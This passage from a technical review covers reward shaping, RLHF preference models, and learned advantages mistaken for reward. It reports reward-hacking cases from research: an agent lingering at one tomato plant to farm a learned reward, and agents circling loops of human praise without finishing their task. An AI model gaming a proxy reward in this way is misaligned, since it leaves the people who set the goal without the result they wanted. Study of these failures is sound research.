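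If the potential of every end state is 0, or the process never ends, the return is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. The reward then gives the agent no basis for choosing one policy over another, even when Φ is the optimal value function V*. In the two-square example with Φ = V*, an agent that walks from A to B to G collects 0 and then 0.9 × (−1), for a return of −0.9. An agent that stays in A forever collects −0.09 at every step, which also adds up to −0.9 after discounting.

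Changes in value can guide the agent if the final state keeps its estimate. Suppose an estimator gives G a value of 1 because it looks like success. Walking straight there now returns 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, much better than −0.9 for never arriving, so the agent goes there quickly. The estimate at the final state has replaced the true reward. If another end state, equally close, merely looks like success and gets a value of 1.2, the agent will go there instead, and more training will not correct it.

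*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) learns a value function from observation alone and proposes the discounted change in it as the agent's reward, because an agent maximising the value directly could get stuck in poor areas where the estimate is wrong. With this reward, the agent no longer gains by lingering in such an area, but it still gains by finishing there. Progress rewards for robots have the same problem.

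### End states need a potential of zero

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) causes problems when an episode can end in more than one state, even if the agent receives the true reward. Grześ gives a counterexample. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to end state g₁ and gives no reward, and another leads to end state g₂ and gives a reward of 100. The designer set the potential of g₁ to 1,000 and that of g₂ to 10.

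| End state | True reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with both potentials at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000γ | 900 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 100 + 10γ | 109 | 100 |

The agent prefers the worthless exit whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. If the process continued after g₁, a later shaping reward would subtract the potential of 1,000, but the episode ends before that happens. Setting Φ to 0 at every end state fixes this by making the last step subtract whatever potential remains. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the end.

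His rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. The state where time runs out counts as an end state for that episode and needs a potential of 0, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent passes through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the usual potential at the time limit. The error is small in their case because the leftover term has a weight of only about 0.04 at γ = 0.99 and 324 steps.

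They also measured a side effect of the rule. Their potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also has a potential of 0 because it is an end state. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Shaping adds the same total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so stepping into lava is never optimal, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the widest field of view died in 22.5% of episodes without shaping and in 53.3% with a potential based on straight-line distance. On a real robot, those extra deaths would matter regardless of the policy the agent eventually learned.

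### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values gives another reason why a bad potential does no lasting damage. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate by some fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. Another receives only the true reward but starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s) for every action. On the first step, both have the error r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Wiewiora shows by induction that their errors stay equal as long as both learners go through the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state,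 including greedy choice and the usual ways of adding random exploration.

A potential is thus a first guess at the values, which the agent replaces as it learns from experience. The result also holds for related algorithms such as Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. For a small table, Wiewiora recommends using the guess as the initial values and leaving the reward unchanged.

The equivalence also implies that choosing a cautious underestimate as the potential can slow learning. In tasks with a goal to find, a learner whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If the initial values are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial, because each action that turns out worse than expected makes the untried ones look better.

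A large neural network that estimates values under shaping has to learn V − Φ instead of V. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this may be harder when Φ depends on the agent's position in a map that isn't in the network's input.

### How much faster do agents learn?

The theorem covers where learning ends if it succeeds, but not how long it takes. In the worst case, an agent without hints may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that an approximate value function can reduce this search.

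They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that gives each action an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the action is tried. Their version also takes a guess Ṽ at the optimal values V*. The guess may be too low, but multiplying it by some factor β must make it at least V* in every state. (This β is unrelated to the degree of conflation.) The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that it explores unpromising states less, and caps its estimate for each state at βṼ. Once the cap for some region is lower than what the agent can get elsewhere, the agent has no reason to explore that region further.

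Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. In the informal version of their theorem, regret has two parts. One grows with the logarithm of T. The other grows with √T, as regret does for plain UCBVI, but depends only on the states that the agent could not rule out using the guess. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. Without a guess, it explores nearly the whole maze, but a good guess lets it rule out the half without the goal.

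The guess steers exploration, and its influence fades with experience. This differs from potential-based shaping, which Gupta and colleagues say practitioners rarely use in its pure form. Unlike shaping, the method also assumes that βṼ is never below V*. If βṼ were too low somewhere, the cap could eliminate a state that the optimal policy needs, although the paper includes a way to find a suitable β during training.

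Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaping alone often wastes a good value estimate. If the potential is V*, the agent could act well by looking only one step ahead, but an ordinary algorithm has no way of knowing this. It keeps the original discount factor and continues to explore for delayed consequences that no longer exist. Their method, HuRL, therefore shortens the agent's horizon as well. With an estimate h of V* and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains on

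reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
discount factor: λγ

At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent maximises r + γh(s′) one step at a time, which means choosing the action with the highest Q* if h is exact. For values in between, the estimate h replaces the future reward that the lower discount factor removes.

Putting value directly into the reward without subtracting anything made the agent wait in B. HuRL does this too, but its lower discount factor prevents the waiting. With λ = 0.5 and h = V*, staying in B gives a reward of 0.45 per step. The discount factor is also 0.45, so staying forever is worth only 0.82, compared with 1 for entering G. At the original discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards would be worth 4.5.

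However, errors in h now matter. If h is within ε of V* in every state, up to an additive constant, the loss from relying on it is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent ends up optimising the true reward.

An estimate's usefulness also depends on more than the size of its errors. Cheng and colleagues compared two value functions as estimates in a chain of ten states, one from a short-sighted policy and one from a policy that moved at random. The random policy earned less from the starting state but gave the better estimate, because its values rose and fell across the chain in the same places as V*.

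Their main experiments used simulated robots and SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, with 30 runs per setting. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, both plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping struggled, while HuRL reached optimal performance much faster. HuRL with an estimate learned from earlier data also learned faster on four tasks with dense rewards. The gain was minor on one of them, and on another HuRL may have settled on a worse solution. Shaping did worse than no shaping, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards, because algorithms like SAC are very sensitive to it. They tuned HuRL's schedule for λ separately for each task, which may account for some of its lead.

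### Choosing and learning potentials since 2025

Distance to the goal is the usual potential in navigation, but the choice of distance measure affects learning. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path around obstacles, using the exact potential-based form for both. The agents saw only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of success over training, so a score of 1 would mean success in every test from the beginning.

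| Potential | Learning score, 7×7 view | Runs that never learned | Learning score, 5×5 view | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 0.44 | 2 of 10 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 0.45 | 1 of 10 |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 0 of 10 |

Without shaping, the agents soon stopped dying but often failed to find the gap. The shortest path to the goal goes through the gap, while a straight line often leads to the lava. Path length is therefore a much better estimate of V* than straight-line distance, and shaping with it helped where shaping with straight-line distance did not. The comparison favours shaping in one respect, though, because computing the shortest path requires a full map, and a designer who has one could often plan the route without any learning.

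On the easier task, which had a wall instead of lava, shaping helped little and sometimes hurt. With the smaller view, all ten unshaped runs learned the task, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. In those three runs, the agents moved in loops until time ran out.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the runs failed because the formula can reward standing still. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives γΦ(s) − Φ(s), a small positive reward equal to 1% of the remaining distance divided by the original distance. These rewards cannot make standing still optimal, but they add up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.1 for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested their explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at end states,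 which turned the small reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the cause is unknown. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, so it is hard to say how common such failures are.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains the potential from a model that handles both images and text. Such a model can be badly wrong about how close a state is to the goal, which would be dangerous if its scores were the reward. When the scores are used as a potential instead, these mistakes leave the optimal policy unchanged, provided that end states have a potential of 0. The paper also improves the potential during training, relying on a result that the guarantee still holds under such changes. The potentials still cancel as long as each step subtracts the number the previous step added.

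A learner can also supply its own potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of V*, which most algorithms already maintain. The method helped in some environments and slowed learning in others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points to a likely weakness of such methods. The estimate determines the shaping rewards, and the agent then updates the estimate from experience that includes those rewards, so an error can feed back into later estimates. The survey suggests taking the potential from a separate copy of the value network and updating that copy less often, but does not present these safeguards as established solutions.

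## When a learned advantage is mistaken for reward

In potential-based shaping, a designer deliberately adds changes in value to the reward. Value can also get into the reward by accident when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and say which is better. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and an agent then trains on it. Fitting requires a preference model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on the reward.

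Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that most algorithms for learning a reward function from human preferences assume the wrong preference model. If they are right, these algorithms learn an estimate of the optimal advantage instead, and engineers have been using it as a reward without realising.

### Two models of how people choose

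The usual model assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. For two segments σ₁ and σ₂ of equal length,

P(a person prefers σ₁) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a large positive difference gives one close to 100%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in a segment. The regret of a single step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the expected return that the agent gives up by taking action a instead of the best action. This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. For a whole segment,

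regret of σ = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ,aₜ)

P(a person prefers σ₁) = logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁)

(In the work on exploration, regret was the total loss over a whole training run. Here it belongs to one segment.)

The two models make different predictions in a simple case. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. But each step away has a regret of 2, because the agent receives −1 for the step and another −1 for the step needed to undo it. The segment that leads away therefore has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the segment that leads towards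 the goal 98% of the time.

The models can also rank segments in opposite orders. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when its segment ends, while a second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, but most people would surely prefer the second. The models also differ when the outcome depends on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, even though buying the ticket is a poor decision.

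To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid. Participants gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost 1 for each move on ordinary road. The regret model predicted their choices between pairs of paths better than partial return did, and produced reward functions that led to better policies.

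The 2022 paper also points out a weakness of partial return. Adding the same number to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which segment is preferred, but it can reverse the task. If each step towards a goal earns +1 instead of −1, the best policy is to never reach the goal.

### What the learner recovers

Both preference models have the same form:

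P(a person prefers σ₁) = logistic(Σ g over σ₁ − Σ g over σ₂)

The function g is the reward r in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage A* in the regret model. In both models, the learning algorithm adjusts g until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people choose by regret, the best fit is A*, up to an added constant, but an engineer who assumes partial return will call it a reward function.

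In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learned function scores a step away from the goal 2 lower than a step towards it, because that difference explains the choices. The learned function therefore contains information about the future that the true reward does not.

### Why the exact advantage is a safe reward

Training on the exact optimal advantage does no harm, because it gives the same rewards as shaping with V* as the potential. Knox and colleagues prove this in another way, with a theorem that covers any reward function whose highest value in every state is exactly 0. Under such a reward, no action earns more than 0, so no policy can have a positive return. The agent can also take an action worth 0 in every state, so a return of 0 is always achievable. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, and the Bellman equation reduces to

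Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × 0 = r(s,a)

Under the theorem's condition, the best actions are those with the highest immediate reward. The optimal advantage function meets this condition, and the actions with zero advantage are the optimal actions under the true reward, so using the optimal advantage as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof also shows that the agent can train with any discount factor, since γ only ever multiplies 0. (The discount factor of the true task still matters, because A* depends on it.)

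The proof treats a policy as optimal if it only takes actions with the highest Q*. This definition can fail if the true task has no discounting and no penalty for delay. Staying in square B of the earlier example then has an advantage of zero, because the agent can still collect its reward later. An agent that stays there forever therefore counts as optimal without ever collecting anything. A small penalty for each step, or a discount factor below 1, rules this out.

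Knox and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why algorithms based on partial return have worked so well even though partial return describes human choices poorly. The learned advantage that is mistaken for reward already contains everything the agent needs to act well.

### Estimates, loops and stopping

A learned estimate of A* will rarely give the best action in every state a score of exactly 0. The estimate will have ordinary errors, and choices between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged. This level doesn't affect an agent that simply picks the highest-scoring action in each state, but it does affect one that adds up scores over time.

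Two rooms, L and R, are enough to show the problem. From L the agent can only cross to R. From R it can cross back or leave, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and we consider two tasks:

- In the errand task, leaving earns 1 and crossing earns nothing. The agent should leave as soon as it can. Crossing back from R has an advantage of −0.19, because it delays the reward by two steps.
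- In the patrol task, each crossing earns 0.1 and leaving earns 0.8. Crossing forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent should never leave. Leaving has an advantage of −0.2.

All other advantages are zero. The table gives the returns of an agent that starts in R and receives the scores as its reward.

| Scores used as reward | Return from leaving at once | Return from crossing forever | What the agent learns |
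|---|---|---|---|
| Errand, exact advantage | 0 | −1 | Leave (correct) |
| Errand, every score 0.15 too high | 0.15 | 0.5 | Cross forever (wrong) |
| Patrol, exact advantage | −0.2 | 0 | Cross forever (correct) |
| Patrol, every score 0.15 too low | −0.35 | −1.5 | Leave (wrong) |

An agent that leaves immediately collects the error of 0.15 once, but an agent that crosses forever collects it at every step, for a discounted total of 1.5. An error above about 0.11 ruins the errand, and one below about −0.02 ends the patrol. Choosing greedily is correct in all four cases because the error is the same for both actions in R.

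Real errors differ from one action to another, so Knox and colleagues add up the undiscounted scores around each loop. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it for unlimited reward and will never choose to stop. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever brings unlimited negative reward, so the agent will stop somewhere, even in a task where it should continue. Discounting weakens both effects.

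This bias can also help. Suppose that in the errand task an estimate gives −0.1 to leaving, −0.05 to crossing back and −0.1 to crossing from L. The greedy agent always crosses back and never finishes. An agent that adds up the scores gets about −0.74 from crossing forever and −0.1 from leaving, so it leaves. The estimate wrongly ranks crossing back above leaving, but because all the scores are negative, crossing forever adds up to a worse total. Using the estimate as a reward should therefore do better than greedy choice when the bias suits the task, and worse when it doesn't.

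### The grid-world experiments

Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 90 grid worlds, each three or five cells high and one or two cells wide. In 60 of them the best policy ends the episode, and in the other 30 it continues forever. The researchers simulated the choices with the regret model. The training sets contained 10, 100 or 1,000 choices between segments of one or two steps, with or without random noise, for a total of 1,080 runs.

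Acting greedily on the estimate and training on it as a reward performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. They differed in the other 75, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction. In the two exceptions, both agents were nearly optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

The prediction came from a close study of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used in the 1,080 runs, so those runs are not an independent test of it. The reasoning about loops is sound without the runs, at least when outcomes are certain. But the runs don't show how often an estimate in a larger task will have a harmful bias. Knox and colleagues also don't know what makes the largest loop total positive or negative, so a designer can't predict the bias before training.

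A direct remedy is to subtract the best action's score from every score in the same state, so that the best action scores exactly 0. In the 90 worlds, this removed all differences between the two uses. Knox and colleagues still advise against it. A designer who is sure that people choose by regret doesn't need the subtraction, because the agent can act greedily on the scores as they are. If people actually choose by partial return, the subtraction can change which policy is best.

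They prefer to change the data. A segment normally stops when the episode does, but it can be extended by keeping the agent in the end state for a reward of 0. In one two-step segment of the errand task, the agent crosses from L and then leaves. In another, it leaves from R and then waits in the end state. Neither contains a mistake, so under the regret model people have no preference between them. If every score before the end state is 0.15 too high, the segments total 0.30 and 0.15, which wrongly predicts a preference for the first. Fitting people's choices between such segments pushes the scores of the best actions towards 0.

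In 30 larger grid worlds with segments of three steps, adding such transitions brought the best scores closer to 0, though not all the way, especially with more data. It greatly improved the agents that used the estimate as a reward and made no noticeable difference to those that acted greedily on it. In the final version of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude more cautiously that when episodes can vary in length, mistaking the advantage for a reward works only with this change to the data, which few researchers make. Many experiments instead force every episode to have the same length, perhaps because this also hides the problem.

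*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a harmful loop in a different experiment, a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes and earns the true reward only on its first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, a standard RLHF method had learned to reward every entry into a square with a tomato, and the agent stayed at one plant. The comparisons had consistently favoured segments with more visits to such squares. This false reward for repetition does not depend on people judging by regret, since a learner can draw the same wrong conclusion from partial returns.

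### Faster learning, and learning that was unnecessary

A reward that contains information about the future should also speed up training. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning in 100 grid worlds, and it learned faster with either the exact advantage or an estimate of it from 100,000 noiseless choices than with the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours the estimate, because they had tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned estimates known to lead to optimal policies.

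In the final version, Knox and colleagues add that choosing actions greedily by the estimated advantage did better than all three. Greedy choice needs no further training, while Q-learning acts badly for many episodes before it rediscovers the ranking of actions already in the estimate. So if the learned function really is an advantage, faster learning is a poor reason to use it as a reward.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) goes further by fitting a policy directly to regret-based choices, with no separate reward and no reinforcement learning. Its experiments compare this approach with one that learns a reward by assuming partial return and then trains an agent on that reward.

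### A different reading of language-model training

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 used RLHF with single-step segments. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Although ChatGPT holds conversations of many turns, this training treats each response as a complete task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

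Knox and colleagues find it hard to justify ignoring later rewards if the scores are rewards, because a response affects the rest of the conversation. The choices don't help set the discount factor γ either, because the partial return of a single step is its reward, whatever γ is.

Both difficulties disappear if people choose by regret. The scores then estimate the optimal advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so picking the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount factor. The code and the resulting model stay the same. On this reading, developers have been choosing greedily by an advantage, which is the safe use of Q* in the two squares, while calling this reward maximisation.

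This account treats a whole response as one action. However, a language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often treat each token as an action in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 until the last token. Knox and colleagues regard this as a search for a high-scoring response, and the search works equally well whether the final score is a reward or an advantage.

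The two readings would lead to different training if developers added up scores over a conversation. Suppose a reward model gives each clear answer 2 and each vague answer 1. Suppose also that clear answers settle a user's problem in two turns, while vague ones take five. The clear conversation then totals 4 and the vague one 5, so the model should learn to be vague. Subtracting 3 from every score doesn't change how any two responses compare, but the totals become −2 and −10. Whether the training favours long conversations therefore depends on a constant that the comparisons do not determine.

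For this reason, Knox and colleagues warn that their results do not justify continuing to assume partial return. The mistake often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode, even with the improved data. They considered this especially important because RLHF was then the main method of making language models safe.

### Do people really judge by regret?

Knox and colleagues' reinterpretation depends on how people choose between segments, and later work by some of the same researchers makes this less clear. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants in the delivery game towards either the regret model or the partial return model. Participants' choices followed the regret model more closely when the screen showed each segment's regret, and the partial return model more closely when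 it showed partial returns. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with ten participants in each group. In a new game, however, only the training in partial return carried over, perhaps because regret is more tiring to calculate. How people choose depends partly on the interface and the instructions.

The same paper separates regret from the change in expected return, which is the reward in a segment plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. The two give identical predictions when outcomes are deterministic, so the 2022 data from the delivery game could not be used to distinguish them. When outcomes depend on luck, a person who judges by the change in expected return will favour a lucky segment, and the learner then recovers the true reward plus the change in V*. Using this function as a reward is ordinary shaping in an undiscounted task, but individual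 scores include luck.

A rater may also have a particular agent in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater assumes perfect driving and so prefers the cliff road, training may send a less capable car over the edge. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed their choices. When a rater imagines a particular agent, the learned function is the advantage for that agent's policy. If that policy is imperfect, the best action can score above 0 even without estimation error. The exact optimal advantage preserves the optimal policy, but that is little help if the agent can't carry the policy out, as in the cliff example.

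Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that regret is not the same as the negative optimal advantage. Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but the agent that produced the segment may not have done so. They therefore replace Q* with the action value under the policy that produced the segment. Suppose a weak policy does better from one state and an optimal policy does better from another. If the data doesn't record which policy produced each segment, the choices will look contradictory, and the learner will treat the contradiction as chance in the environment. Their method labels each segment with its policy to avoid this.

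*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models and reports consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human-preference data. These gains are a good reason to use the method but only indirect evidence about how people judge. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It assumes that a rater can foresee where the policy under evaluation will lead, which may require much less knowledge than comparing that policy with optimal behaviour.

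Greedy choice has its own weakness when segments are longer than one step. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that a choice between two segments constrains only their total scores, while both greedy choice and reinforcement learning rely on the scores of individual steps. Many different step scores add up to the same totals. In a small grid world, a large number of overlapping segments can resolve most of this ambiguity, but a robot's data are less likely to cover enough combinations. *PAWS* therefore scores only whole segments. It trains the policy to imitate the actions in recorded segments, giving more weight to those with a higher total advantage. In simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks, this worked better than existing methods that use scores for single steps.

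## What human trainers and raters report

Choices between segments are indirect evidence of how people judge behaviour, because a preference model has to turn them into numbers. In some experiments, people watch an agent take one action, then give the number themselves as a reward or punishment. They often base it on whether the action was a good idea, which depends on what it leads to. An engineer who trains an agent on these numbers assumes instead that people are reporting reward.

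### Training virtual dogs

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train virtual dogs. In a yard of three by three tiles, the dogs had to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In each of 24 trials, a different dog took one step, and the participant rewarded or punished it on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with doing nothing in the middle. The trials covered every possible step, so each participant's responses formed a complete reward function.

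The researchers wanted to know what people expect a learner to do with a treat. Under the reward-maximising hypothesis, the dog wants more treats, so a good teacher makes sure it collects the most by doing the task. Under the action-feedback hypothesis, a treat tells the dog that its last action was correct. A dog that cares only about the next treat behaves the same way in both cases. The hypotheses predict different behaviour when the rewards around a loop of actions add up to a positive total, because only a far-sighted dog that wants treats would exploit the loop.

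Ho and colleagues looked at a six-step loop that follows the path for three steps and returns through the garden to where it started. The feedback for one lap totaled +1.20 on average and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that doesn't discount future rewards can always gain another 1.20 by walking one more lap before entering the house, so it never goes in, however large the reward for entering.

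Most participants made the loop profitable even though they credited the dogs with some foresight. In their answers, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. If praise and scolding are equally strong, only a dog with a discount factor above about 0.79 per step would have this preference. A belief that dogs are too short-sighted to exploit the loop therefore does not seem to explain the participants' feedback.

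The participants fell into two large groups of 17 and a mixed group of five. One large group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the action-feedback hypothesis predicts. The other rewarded any step on the path, even one that led away from the house. A reward-maximising dog could exploit this by pacing back and forth. Twelve of these 17 people had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of this pattern. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

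The first group's feedback resembles an advantage function whose values are all too high, as in the errand task. The exact advantage of a correct step is 0, but these participants gave a treat for it.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days, with its movements fixed in advance by the researchers. The dog improved until it made no mistakes on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked the loop. This time the average total for the loop was +0.67, and 24 of the 37 participants gave a positive total. Their rewards for correct steps shrank over time but stayed above zero, so some people seem to reduce rewards gradually without stopping them completely.

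These dogs never changed their behaviour in response to feedback, so *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people taught real learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Across three sets of experiments, people again showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher could remove the loop by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the rewards for forward ones. The second remedy is close to potential-based shaping, and few people seem to adopt it on their own.

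### Agents that collected praise without finishing

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied what happens when an algorithm adds up human feedback. A trainer presses one key for reward and another for punishment, a program fits a model to these signals, and the agent uses the model as its reward function. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects of this kind had mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, although values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward. They suspected that the low discount factors were hiding a problem.

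People tend to give more praise than punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were teaching agents that could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. With so much praise, the rewards around some loop in the task are likely to add up to a positive total. If a loop earns 0.5 per step on average, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can expect a return of about 50 from repeating it, which may exceed anything the trainer gives for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

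Knox and Stone first tested it on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They had reward models from 19 people who had trained agents on this task, and they trained new agents on each model at 15 discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps. At 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Performance at 1 was often good early in training and then collapsed, as the agent learned that it could collect more predicted praise without reaching the top.

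Those trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents live, each with one of five discount factors. The agent was a simulated robot that had to cross a 30-cell grid to find water, which took at least 19 moves. Training succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Trainers adapted to some extent. At 0.99 and above, most of them punished more than they praised, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 reward models still contained a loop with a positive total reward, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

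One remedy is to keep the discount factor low. At 0, the agent takes the action it predicts the trainer will most approve of, which is the same as using Q* greedily in the two-squares example. This works with the feedback people naturally give, but the trainer has to teach every step and can't convey the goal itself.

The other remedy is to let the task continue. When the robot reaches the water, it returns to the start, and the algorithm counts later praise as a consequence of reaching the water, so finishing no longer cuts the agent off from praise. Adding the same amount to every reward also no longer changes the best policy, as in the three-state world. Knox and Stone tested this with 107 trainers and found similar success rates at all discount factors below 1.

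Agents trained with a lower discount factor avoid loops but adapt less well when their route is blocked. When Knox and Stone blocked the best path after training, 9 of the 19 agents that had learned the task at a discount factor of 0.99 still found the water within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, and none did below 0.9.

The continuing version worked well only when the algorithm could recalculate the value of every cell many times per step, which is practical with 30 cells but not with millions. A second algorithm concentrated its calculations on cells near the agent, as methods for larger problems usually do. Its agents first reached the water after 272 steps on average, compared with 93 for the original algorithm. All values started at 0, and Knox and Stone suspect that praise again caused the problem by making familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, so the agent stayed where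 it was.

A continuing task also corrects for overly generous praise only when the excess is the same in every state. The agent would still get stuck at the instrumental goal, where the proxy reward is too high relative to the other states.

Knox and Stone considered making all feedback negative, so that the agent would always have an incentive to end the episode. They rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the episode is a success. If a robot can also end it by falling into a pit that is closer than the goal, the robot learns from constant negative feedback to jump in.

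### Choices that include a forecast

People who compare clips can also put value into their answers. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, model this with the bootstrapped return, which is the reward in a clip plus the value of the state where it ends:

score of a clip = r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V is the person's own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow. As in the earlier preference models, the probability that the person chooses a clip is the logistic function of its score minus the other clip's score.

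In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot is looking for treasure and gets a reward of −1 for each step. It takes one step left in clip A and two steps right in clip B, so clip A has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2). But a person who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer clip B, while a person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer clip A. Partial return can't explain this difference because it doesn't depend on what people believe about the grid.

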